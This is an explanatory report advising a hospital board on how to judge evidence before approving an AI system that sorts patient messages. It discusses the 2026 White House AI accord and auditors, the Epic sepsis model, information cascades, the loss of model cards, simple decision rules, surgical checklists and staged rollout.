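Hospitals may soon hear more about audits of the models inside the products they buy. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess it. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

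The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It originally gave no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and to aim for the board committee to meet by then.

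Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. In January a company could therefore truthfully say that it had hired an independent auditor, even if the auditor had not yet examined anything. A vendor might repeat this as a selling point for a product built on that company's model. The hospital board should give this claim no weight until it can read the auditor's report. Even then, the audit would cover the developer's controls on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not the sorting of patient messages.

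Desai criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Schellman could gain business from stricter rules, but readers can check the criticism themselves because the accord is only two pages long.

### Proposals for accrediting auditors

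Accreditation would let buyers check an auditor's qualifications. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", similar to the board that inspects the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Governments could increase demand for audits by requiring them for the AI they buy, especially for health care and defence. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (June 2026) includes a part on independent verification.

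The British government took a more gradual approach in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assessment methods and accrediting the firms that carry out assessments. It preferred to start with the professionals, because accrediting firms requires agreed standards, and those for AI were still immature. It planned to bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and define the skills assessors need. It also announced an £11 million fund for new ways of testing AI.

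Waiting for better standards before accrediting AI auditors avoids officially approving methods that may not work, but it leaves hospitals to choose among auditors whose competence they cannot judge. Some accreditation already exists for narrower tasks, such as issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for firms that issue these certificates, and national accreditation bodies can check firms against it.

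Accreditation can show that an auditor is able to do the work, but not that they did it. The audit teams in Gujarat needed technical qualifications, but many still reported false readings. An accreditation programme would therefore need to recheck some audits as well as examine the auditors' credentials.

For now, the hospital board can ask who accredited the auditor and for what kind of work, then confirm the answer with the accreditation body. A firm accredited to audit management procedures may never have tested a language model on patients' messages. The board could accept the firm's certificate as evidence about the vendor's procedures and hire someone else to test the system.

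## What can be learned from organisations that already use a system

The vendor of the message-sorting system may tell the hospital board that 50 hospitals already use it. How much this should reassure the board depends on why those hospitals spent their own money on the system and what they have measured since.

### Why fifty purchases can reveal no more than two

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 how sensible people can end up copying one another's mistakes. In what they called an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and stop using their own information.

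A small example, separate from the hospital case, shows how this happens. Clinics decide one after another whether to buy a device that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each clinic runs its own check, which is right 70% of the time. Each clinic can also see what earlier clinics chose, but not their check results. A clinic buys if the device seems more likely to be good than bad, and tosses a coin if the chances are even.

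The first clinic follows its own check. If it buys, the second clinic can infer that the first check was favourable. The second clinic buys if its own check is also favourable. If not, the two checks cancel out and the second clinic decides by tossing a coin. The chance that both clinics buy is therefore 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 0.595, for a good device, and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 0.195, for a bad one. Two purchases therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 3, which raises the probability that the device is good from 0.50 to about 0.75.

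The third clinic will now buy whatever its own check shows, because an unfavourable result would lower the probability only to 0.57. The fourth clinic knows this, so it learns nothing from the third purchase and buys for the same reason. This applies to each later clinic too, so the probability is still 0.75 by the fiftieth purchase.

If the device is bad, there is about a one in four chance that the clinics will end up in a cascade of buying it. If all 50 had published the results of their checks, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time. A cascade is easy to break with an independent test. If a published test that is right 80% of the time gives an unfavourable result, the probability that the device is good falls from 0.75 to 0.43, which makes it more likely bad than good despite the 50 purchases.

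People copy others less readily in experiments than in this model. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 laboratory studies in 2010 and found that participants tended to stick with their own information until it was about twice as likely to be wrong as right. Later purchases may therefore carry some information. But the model also assumes that every buyer has checked the system, and a hospital that bought one after a single sales presentation may have had no useful information about it.

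### Doctors, farmers and their neighbours

The best-known study of how professionals take up a new product concerns tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in the United States in 1953. James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel asked doctors in four Illinois cities which colleagues they turned to for advice, discussed cases with and saw socially. They then used pharmacy records to find out when 125 of the doctors first prescribed the drug. Doctors with many ties to colleagues started earlier. In the first months, doctors who knew each other also tended to start at about the same time. The researchers concluded in 1957 that doctors had influenced one another while they were still unsure about the new drug.

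Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalysed the data in 2001, adding a measure of how heavily drug companies had advertised tetracycline. Once they allowed for this, the evidence that doctors had influenced one another disappeared. Two doctors who are friends may both start prescribing a drug because a sales campaign reached them in the same month, even if they never discuss it.

In 2011, however, Van den Bulte, Raghuram Iyengar and Thomas Valente studied a newer drug and, after allowing for sales visits, did find that doctors influenced each other. Doctors who prescribed the drug heavily had more influence. The reanalysis still gives the hospital board a good reason to ask when the 50 hospitals bought the system. If most of them signed in the same few months, they may have been responding to the same discount.

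Farmers in southern Ghana had better information about their neighbours. Many switched from maize and cassava to pineapples for export, and the share growing pineapples in the area rose from under 10% in 1990 to over 46% in 1997. Pineapples needed fertiliser, but nobody was sure how much. Timothy Conley and Christopher Udry recorded which farmers talked to one another about farming, how much fertiliser each used and how much profit each made.

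Conley and Udry reported in 2010 that farmers moved towards the amount of fertiliser used by contacts who had done surprisingly well, and away from that used by contacts who had done surprisingly badly. New growers responded most. Farmers also gave more weight to news from experienced growers and from people about as wealthy as themselves. To check whether shared weather or soil explained the pattern, Conley and Udry repeated the analysis for maize and cassava, which everyone already knew how to grow, and found no such pattern.

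The farmers learned from their neighbours' results as well as their choices, which made the neighbours' experience worth following. A poor pineapple harvest is also much easier to notice than a missed urgent message.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they receive antibiotics early. Epic, the leading American supplier of medical records software, developed a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk and can alert staff when it is high. Epic built the original version from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported in its own documents that the model scored 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

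In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The model scored 0.63. At an alert setting within the range that Epic recommended, it performed as follows:

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Sepsis cases that the model flagged | 33% |
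| Sepsis cases that the model missed | 67% |
| Share of all hospital stays that it flagged | 18% |
| Flagged stays in which the patient had sepsis | 12% |

Staff would therefore have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Some of those alerts would also have given them no new information. Only 183 of the 2,552 cases involved a patient whom the model flagged and clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

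Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as a real customer should. Tuning the alert setting can reduce missed cases but add false alarms, or the reverse. It cannot change the score of 0.63, which summarises performance across every possible setting. Retraining the model on local patients could change the score.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from timing. Researchers at the same university reported in 2024 that the model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. A model can look accurate by detecting that doctors already suspect an infection, which is of little use to those doctors.

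A hospital could still benefit from Epic's model. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients tested sending the model's alerts to both doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. This does not contradict the other finding, because the trial tested the alerts together with a pharmacist's response, in one emergency department. A hospital without a pharmacist available to respond could not assume it would get the same result.

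In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and recommended that hospitals train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures and the experience of hospitals that used only the old version are therefore weak evidence about the version a hospital would install today.

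Hundreds of hospitals used the model, but a buyer who took each adoption as a favourable judgement of its quality would have been badly misled. The model came with records software that hospitals had often chosen years earlier for other reasons, and STAT reported in 2021 that Epic had offered hospitals financial incentives linked partly to the use of its algorithms. Nobody has shown that the hospitals were in a cascade, and some may have tested the model carefully without publishing the results.

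Records suppliers still have a strong influence on which AI hospitals use. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals. Those with Epic's records software were about 20 percentage points more likely to use predictive or generative AI than those with other suppliers, after adjusting for size, finances and other differences. Among hospitals that used AI to write messages to patients, 77% relied only on a tool from their records supplier. This may be sensible, because such tools fit more easily into the software that staff already use, but it means that many hospitals' choices of AI follow from their earlier choice of records supplier.

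### How many hospitals test AI on their own data

Earlier users can report useful results only if they have measured something. In January 2025 Paige Nong and colleagues published an analysis of a 2023 survey in which 65% of American hospitals said they used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. If the 50 hospitals with the message-sorting system were typical of this group, about 20 would have no local figures on accuracy.

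The hospitals that tested their models tended to have higher profit margins, belong to larger health systems or have the skills to develop their own models. An independent hospital with little money may therefore find many results from large academic centres but few from hospitals like itself.

Federal analysts reported higher figures from the 2024 survey. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 82% said they had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% said they had evaluated it for bias, and 79% said they had evaluated it after putting it into use. Some of the increase may come from differences in the survey questions and in how the analysts counted the answers. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counts hospitals that evaluated "most or all" of their predictive AI, so a hospital can be counted without having tested the product a buyer is interested in.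 *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* still describes limited testing on local data as a notable gap.

Hospitals reported all of these figures themselves, and the surveys do not show how good the tests were. One hospital might have had clinicians regrade 1,000 cases, while another might have looked at the vendor's dashboard for a week.

Experience with newer tools is also short. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, while an earlier study found that 32% did in 2024. Many of the hospitals a buyer could have called in 2025 had therefore used these tools for less than a year.

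### The end of the model-card requirement

American hospitals will soon have to work harder to get basic facts about some AI tools. Since January 2025, suppliers of federally certified records software have had to provide 31 facts about any predictive tool they offer with it. These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed in testing and how the supplier will monitor it. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the resulting document, called a model card, to a nutrition label.

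The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, had proposed removing 34 of its 60 criteria. The final version, published in October, removed only 14, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But it still dropped the model cards and suppliers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

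ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that lighter requirements will give suppliers more time for hospitals' needs and bring more competitors into the market. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for dropping the cards: clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and other federal rules already cover the safety of algorithms.

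A large majority of the public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not clinicians at the bedside. This answers the first argument well, but it doesn't show how many committees used the cards. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which weakens the argument about other rules.

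The cards were limited as evidence because suppliers wrote them and they could not show how a tool would perform in a new hospital. But every supplier had to cover the same 31 points, so a buyer could easily compare products and notice a vague answer. After December, a missing card will be weaker evidence that a supplier has something to hide, because the supplier may just have stopped producing cards.

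Hospitals can replace much of this through their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the 31 facts in the purchase agreement and again whenever the model changes. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, also has voluntary cards, which the Minnesota health leaders in *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference* named among the resources they found valuable. A hospital with certified software should save copies of its current cards before the requirement ends, so that it can later compare them with how the tools have performed.

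### How to question earlier users

The hospital board should first ask for the names of all the hospitals that have bought the message-sorting system. Vendors usually offer only two or three reference customers, and they have an incentive to choose satisfied ones. Suppose a hospital that has carefully counted missed urgent messages would report a good result 85% of the time if the system is sound and 30% of the time if it is unsound. A good report from one such hospital, picked at random by the board, would raise the board's probability that the system is sound from 0.60 to 0.81. If the vendor picked the best of five such hospitals, the same report would raise it only to 0.64, because an unsound system would still get at least one good report from five hospitals 83% of the time.

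The table compares this with other things the board might hear. The percentages are assumptions, but they show how much the details matter.

| What the board learns about one other hospital | Chance if the system is sound | Chance if it is unsound | Board's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bought the system because others had | 90% | 90% | 0.60 |
| It is satisfied, but has not counted missed urgent messages | 90% | 75% | 0.64 |
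| It counted them and got a good result, but the vendor chose it from five | Almost 100% | 83% | 0.64 |
| It counted them and got a good result, but its patients are very different | 75% | 45% | 0.71 |
| It counted them and got a good result, and the board chose it at random | 85% | 30% | 0.81 |

Hospitals that have stopped using the system are especially worth finding. Suppose 45 of the 50 current users are satisfied, which is 90%. If another 15 hospitals bought the system and gave it up, and only three of those were satisfied, then satisfaction among all buyers is 48 out of 65, or 74%. The vendor may not name the hospitals that left, but the board's own nurses and IT staff probably know people at other hospitals, and old press releases can reveal customers that no longer appear on the vendor's website. The board should ask each hospital why it stopped, because some will have left for reasons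 that hardly matter to the board, such as a merger.

Problems with a system may not appear in the public record. In the first three months of Medicare's six-state AI pilot, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors without announcing it. According to Nonalgorithmic, the demands became public only because a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued for the records. A board searching the news for complaints about those vendors at the time might have found nothing about the demands.

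The same records show how often clinicians overruled the AI, which the final decisions alone would not. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%, so they overturned more than half of the cases the AI did not approve. The board should ask other hospitals for the equivalent figure, which is how often nurses change the system's grades and in which direction. A low figure is reassuring only if the nurses actually read the messages.

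When the board calls another hospital, it could ask:

- Why did you choose this system, and did you test it before you bought it?
- How many urgent messages has it marked as routine, and how did you find them?
- How long did urgent messages wait for an answer before and after you installed it?
- Which version are you using, and what settings did you change?
- What extra staff or checks did you need to make it work?

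The fifth question matters because of cases like Cleveland, where the pharmacists may have contributed as much as the alerts. The board should put these questions to both the manager who bought the system and a nurse who uses it, since the manager may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

Like the pineapple growers, the board should give most weight to experienced users in similar circumstances. For message sorting, these are hospitals with a similar mix of patients' languages and ages, the same records software and about as many nurses per message. A famous teaching hospital with its own data scientists may be a worse guide than a small hospital in the next county. Results from two or three similar hospitals that have regraded a sample of messages would be more useful to the board than the rest of the 50 names on the list. If none of the 50 has regraded a sample, the board's probability should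 stay close to 0.60.

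## Combining the evidence with simple rules

By the time it votes, the hospital board may have an audit report, a certificate, the opinions of two specialists and notes from calls to other hospitals. The board could combine these using Bayes' rule, but it would have to judge how much each item adds to those already counted, and it will rarely have figures for that. Simple rules can help, provided the board first removes any items that repeat the same evidence.

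### Counting the same evidence twice

In the earlier example, the auditor passes 95% of sound systems and 40% of unsound ones. Its pass raised the board's probability that the system is sound from 0.60 to 0.78, just short of the 0.80 needed for approval. Suppose the vendor then sends a second passing report, from another firm with the same pass rates. If the second firm ran its own tests and its mistakes are unrelated to the first firm's, the probability rises to 0.89 and the board can approve. If the second firm reused the first firm's tests, its report adds no new evidence and the probability stays at 0.78.

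As with specialists, partial independence can be enough. To raise the board's confidence that the system is sound above 0.80, the second firm needs to fail only about 16% of the unsound systems that passed the first audit, as long as it still passes 95% of sound ones.

The mistake grows with the number of documents. Suppose the vendor has one validation study, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a consultant's report, an industry award and a customer's recommendation all rely on it. A board that treated these as four separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.5, would reach a probability of 0.88, but the study alone justifies only 0.69. People seem prone to this error because, according to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, they tend to treat clues as independent unless they have strong evidence otherwise.

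To find shared sources, the board's secretary can write down who ran the test behind each document, which messages they used, who labelled those messages, and which version of the system they tested. The board then counts documents that rest on the same test as one piece of evidence. Identical figures or odd phrases in two reports are a reason to check more closely for a shared source. The board can also ask the second auditor, "If the first audit turned out to be wrong, would your conclusion change?"

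Separate tests can still miss the same problem. If both firms tested only English messages, both could pass a system that fails in Spanish. A small test in Spanish would then add more evidence than a third audit in English.

### Giving every cue the same weight

Once the duplicates are gone, the simplest method is for the board to pick a few cues, meaning facts that suggest the system is or isn't sound, and count each equally.

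Simple rules like this have often done better than expert judgement. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared three ways of making a prediction from the same information. In the first, people judged each case as a whole. The other two used formulas, one giving every cue equal weight and the other using weights fitted to earlier cases. The table shows how closely each set of predictions matched the outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

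| What they predicted | People's judgement | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time, although the comparison with the admissions committee in the last row used only 23 students. Equal weights also beat fitted weights except in the psychiatric study, which had far more data. It covered 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per score, while the study of grades had 90 students and ten measures. According to Dawes, fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per cue to do better than equal weights. A hospital with five cues would need the outcomes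 of 75 to 100 earlier AI purchases, which probably no hospital has.

Dawes thought people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. His formulas depended on experts to pick the relevant cues and to know whether each one counted for or against. In one of his examples, Denver's police wanted a new bullet and their opponents thought it too destructive. Researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those goals. Since the policymakers could not agree on how much each goal should count, the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the old one and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city adopted it. A hospital board can divide the work the same way by choosing the criteria itself and leaving the ratings to specialists.

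Critics objected that Dawes's measure of accuracy ignored that some mistakes are more serious than others. He replied that most such decisions involve picking the best of several options, for which a good ranking is enough. That reply works for a hospital choosing among three vendors, but less well for a board deciding whether to approve a single system, because a system can rank first and still be unsound.

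The board has to work out how many favourable cues would bring the probability that a system is sound up to its approval threshold. Suppose it has five independent cues, each favourable for two thirds of sound systems and one third of unsound ones. Each favourable cue then doubles the odds that the system is sound, and each unfavourable one halves them. If the board starts with a probability of 0.6, three favourable cues out of five raise it to 0.75 and four raise it to 0.92, so the board should require at least four to meet its threshold.

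### Conditions that nothing can offset

If the board only counts the points for and against a system, any strength can make up for any weakness. A data-security certificate could cancel out the lack of any test on patient messages, which makes no sense if the board's main worry is missed messages. The board can therefore set conditions that a system must meet whatever its other merits, such as never closing a message that no nurse has read.

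Every such condition will also exclude some good systems. If 90% of good systems meet each condition, and the conditions are independent, three conditions together exclude 27% of good systems and eight exclude 57%. Boards that add a condition after every bad experience will eventually reject most systems they review. It is better to reserve these conditions for harms that the hospital could not accept or repair.

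### A short sequence of questions

A fast-and-frugal tree is a short list of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. *Active learning with human heuristics* specifies that each question appears only once, and that at least one answer to each question, and both answers to the last, end the process with a decision. The user can therefore often stop after one or two questions, and the remaining questions cannot change the decision.

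The best-known medical example comes from a 100-bed rural hospital. In 1984 and 1985, doctors on its family practice service sent 97 of 108 patients with suspected heart trouble (90%) to the coronary care unit, although only 24 of the 108 had had a heart attack. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997) reports a test of a chart that estimated each patient's risk from seven yes-or-no findings. For a year, trainee doctors had the chart in some weeks but not in others. It seemed to make no difference, as they sent 57% of patients to the unit when they had the chart and 53% when they didn't.

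The doctors had already changed their behaviour. In November 1987, several months before the trial, Green had presented the chart at a departmental conference. The doctors sent 56% of patients to the unit in the first half of 1988, 54% during the trial and 64% in the six months after it. Of the 15 trial patients who had heart attacks, the doctors had sent 13 to the unit on admission.

Green and Mehr think that the doctors had learned which findings mattered and no longer needed the probabilities. Months later, the doctors could still name the findings but not the numbers. The researchers also calculated how two simple rules would have performed. Under the first, patients went to the unit if they had more than two of the findings. Under the second, a short sequence of checks, patients went to the unit if their heart tracing showed a particular change, or if chest pain was their main complaint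 and they had at least one other finding. Both rules did about as well as the chart.

This is weaker evidence for decision trees than later accounts suggest. *The power of simplicity* says the researchers "developed and implemented" a tree to replace the chart, but the 1997 paper reports only a calculation, and no doctor in the study used the tree. The study was small and took place in one hospital, and the drop in admissions could have had other causes. Doctors may have become more careful because colleagues had begun to comment on unnecessary admissions. Hagen's 1997 editorial on the study, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, points out that the doctors also received informal feedback over several months.

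The chart's developers selected its seven findings from 57 candidates by studying which ones predicted heart trouble. A board that writes down five sensible questions about AI also has a simple rule, but no such research to support it.

### The argument over simple rules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that simple rules can be both faster and more accurate than complicated ones. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews cases in which people predict better by ignoring information. A model with many adjustable weights will fit not only the real patterns in past cases but also coincidences that won't recur. When data are few or noisy, the resulting errors can outweigh the benefit of the extra information. In software engineering, for example, *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2018) found that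 decision trees of five lines or fewer predicted defects better than the leading methods.

The philosophers Bishop and Trout think experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and follow a simple formula, though they admit that finding the formula takes expertise.

Critics accept that simple rules can work but doubt that they work better than other methods. In 2003 Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and two colleagues compared Gigerenzer's best-known rule with several standard learning methods at guessing which of two cities is larger. The rule did well, but not noticeably better than the others. A rule can also be too simple. In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, the smallest decision trees that fitted all the past examples made more mistakes on new ones than slightly larger trees did.

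Gigerenzer also had a long dispute with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed that mental shortcuts lead people into predictable errors. That dispute matters less here because it was mostly about how people think without a written rule. Kahneman recommended simple formulas like the ones Dawes described.

The main difficulty for an approver is that both sides tested their rules on cases with known outcomes, and nobody has done this for AI approvals. The board therefore cannot know how well its cues work. The research supports equal weights over elaborate scoring with invented weights, but it does not show that either would pick out sound AI systems.

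Simple rules are least reliable for rare disasters. If one system in 100 has a catastrophic fault, there is about a 60% chance that a record of 50 past purchases contains no example of it. A rule could have a perfect record on those 50 and still be useless against the fault. Weights fitted to the same record would have the same problem, so the remedy is to attach a condition to the approval that limits the damage a fault could do.

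Rules also become less reliable once vendors learn them. In the five-cue example, a system with at least four favourable cues has an average probability of 0.94 of being sound. Suppose every vendor then learns how to obtain three of the cues, perhaps by buying certificates. A system then needs only one of the other two to pass, and that probability falls to 0.71. This is another reason to rely on cues that are hard to fake and on tests that use messages the vendor has not seen.

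### Why a checklist worked in some hospitals and not in others

A good list of questions is no use if people tick the boxes without checking the answers. Surgery provides the best evidence of how much this matters. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on eight hospitals in eight countries that introduced a 19-item checklist, with steps such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The death rate fell from 1.5% in the 3,733 operations studied before the change to 0.8% in the 3,955 studied after it, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

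In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals before the province adopted these checklists with a similar number afterwards. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

One likely reason is the way hospitals introduced the list. In the eight-hospital study, each site had a local leader, and the researchers helped with training and visited in person. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the list, but not to train their teams. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals said they had some kind of educational programme, so the difference may lie in the quality of those programmes. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*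 contrasts Ontario with South Carolina, where a more sustained effort accompanied a 22% fall in deaths.

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but such reports can be badly wrong. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* found from videos of 45 operations at one hospital that staff had completed 47% of the checklist items, while the patients' records showed 89%. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a similar gap in a Belgian surgical team.

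The original result may also have been too optimistic. The eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching, and there was no comparison group. Ontario had less room to improve because fewer patients died there to begin with. Even in the original study, the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies, 18 of which measured deaths. Deaths fell significantly in four of the 18, and none of those four was in a developed country. But the review also includes a randomised trial in Norway in which complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, so the list can help in a rich country too.

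The easiest precaution for the hospital board is to require evidence for every tick. The secretary can note beside each answer which document supports it and who checked it, and an answer without this note counts as a "no".

### An example tree for approving an AI system

The illustrative tree below combines three fixed conditions with two further questions, either of which can lead to approval. Nobody has tested whether it identifies sound systems.

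| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the system wrongly marks a message as routine, will a nurse still read it the same day? | Continue | Refuse |
| 2. Has someone the vendor did not choose tested this version on messages like the hospital's? | Continue | Wait for such a test |
| 3. In that test, did the system miss fewer urgent messages than the hospital's present arrangement? | Continue | Refuse |
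| 4. Will the vendor put that result in the contract, and can it afford to pay if the system does worse? | Approve | Continue |
| 5. Has a similar hospital, chosen by the board, counted missed urgent messages and got a good result? | Approve | Refuse |

Some assumed figures show why the exits are where they are. Suppose 90% of sound systems and 40% of unsound ones would pass the test in question 3. A pass raises the board's probability that the system is sound from 0.60 to 0.77, which is not quite enough to stop. Suppose also that vendors would accept the contract term for 60% of sound systems and 30% of unsound ones. Acceptance then raises the probability to 0.87, and the board can stop. A refusal lowers it to 0.66, but a good report from another hospital, with the likelihood ratio of 2.8 used earlier, would raise it to 0.85. These figures assume that the three pieces of evidence are independent,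 so the other hospital must have done its own count.

Suppose a large vendor has 50 customers, a data-security report, a certificate for its management procedures and an excellent score in its own tests. Nurses would still read every message the same day, but no outsider has tested the current version on patient messages. The board therefore stops at question 2 and asks for a test. If it had given the vendor's four strengths and the missing test equal weight, it would have approved the system.

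A small vendor has three customers and no certificates. Nurses would again read every message the same day. A reviewer hired by a group of hospitals has tested the current version on messages from similar patients. Of 400 urgent messages, the system missed 20 and the hospital's present arrangement missed 48. The vendor cannot afford to back the contract term, so the board goes on to question 5. It calls a similar hospital and learns that staff there regraded a sample of their own messages and found few mistakes, so it approves the system.

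The large vendor's system may still be the better of the two, so the board waits for a test instead of refusing. The tree can also stop too early. If a vendor accepts the contract term, the board approves without calling another hospital, but a bad report from that hospital would have lowered the probability from 0.87 to 0.59. A board that can get a report by phone should do so anyway.

A group of hospitals could begin testing the tree on systems they have already bought. Someone who does not know how each purchase turned out would answer the five questions using only the documents available at the time of purchase, and the group would compare the answers with what happened.

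## Starting small with trial runs and staged rollout

If nobody independent has tested the message-sorting system on suitable messages, the hospital can run a test itself without putting every patient at risk. In a staged rollout, a hospital expands its use of a system step by step, taking each step only if the results of the previous one were good enough.

### Four stages and their pass marks

The table shows how the hospital board could arrange this. It assumes the hospital receives 10,000 messages a month and 8% are urgent, about the share of hazardous messages in the Medicaid study.

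| Stage | What it can reveal | Who is exposed to mistakes | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the system grades every message, but nobody acts on the grades | How many urgent messages it misses, and how often it breaks down | No patients, although the vendor's software handles their private messages | It catches at least 90% of urgent messages and flags at most 20% of routine ones |
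| Limited trial: it sorts a tenth of messages for three months, and a nurse reads each one within two hours | Whether urgent messages get quicker answers | The senders of about 3,000 messages, with close checking | It misses at most 24 of about 240 urgent messages, and urgent messages get quicker answers than elsewhere in the hospital |
| Wider use: it sorts messages for half the clinics, and a nurse reads each one the same day | Whether it works with other staff and patients, and in busy weeks | Half the hospital's patients, with less checking | It stays within the same limits in every clinic, and for messages in Spanish |
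| Full use | Rare or slow harms, and any decline in performance | Every patient who writes | No final pass mark, but a limit on missed messages that sends the system back to an earlier stage |

The board should write down the pass marks before it sees any results, because people who have spent months on a project will be tempted to call a mediocre result good enough. Basu and colleagues took their requirements for use without a physician from the trial of the first autonomous AI diagnostic device the FDA authorised. That device, which detects diabetic eye disease, had to catch more than 85% of cases and correctly clear more than 82.5% of people without the disease. The researchers also fixed every tool's settings before the final test, so nobody could pick the setting that worked best on it. A hospital without such a precedent can use its present arrangement as the standard.

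### Shadow running

Vendors usually test on past cases, and systems often do worse on new ones. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. The study's score falls with both missed side effects and false alarms, and equals 1 if there are none. For detecting current side effects, the software scored 0.92 on past notes and 0.72 in a three-month shadow run on 884 new notes. The 0.72 also covers how well the software recorded the side effects' causes and the doctors' certainty, but the software had scored above 0.9 on those in the past notes too.

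Not every system declines this much. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports only a modest fall in performance for a model that predicts deaths after surgery. A board cannot tell in advance how much its own system will decline, so a local check is worthwhile, as *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

Shadow running can also help a hospital prepare for live use. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital trust that used the results to choose its software's settings and write its safety documents. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* says researchers should try to make the system fail before anyone relies on it, for example with X-rays distorted by metal implants. For a system that reads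 patient messages, the hospital might try messages with no punctuation, or requests for a new prescription that mention chest pain in the last line.

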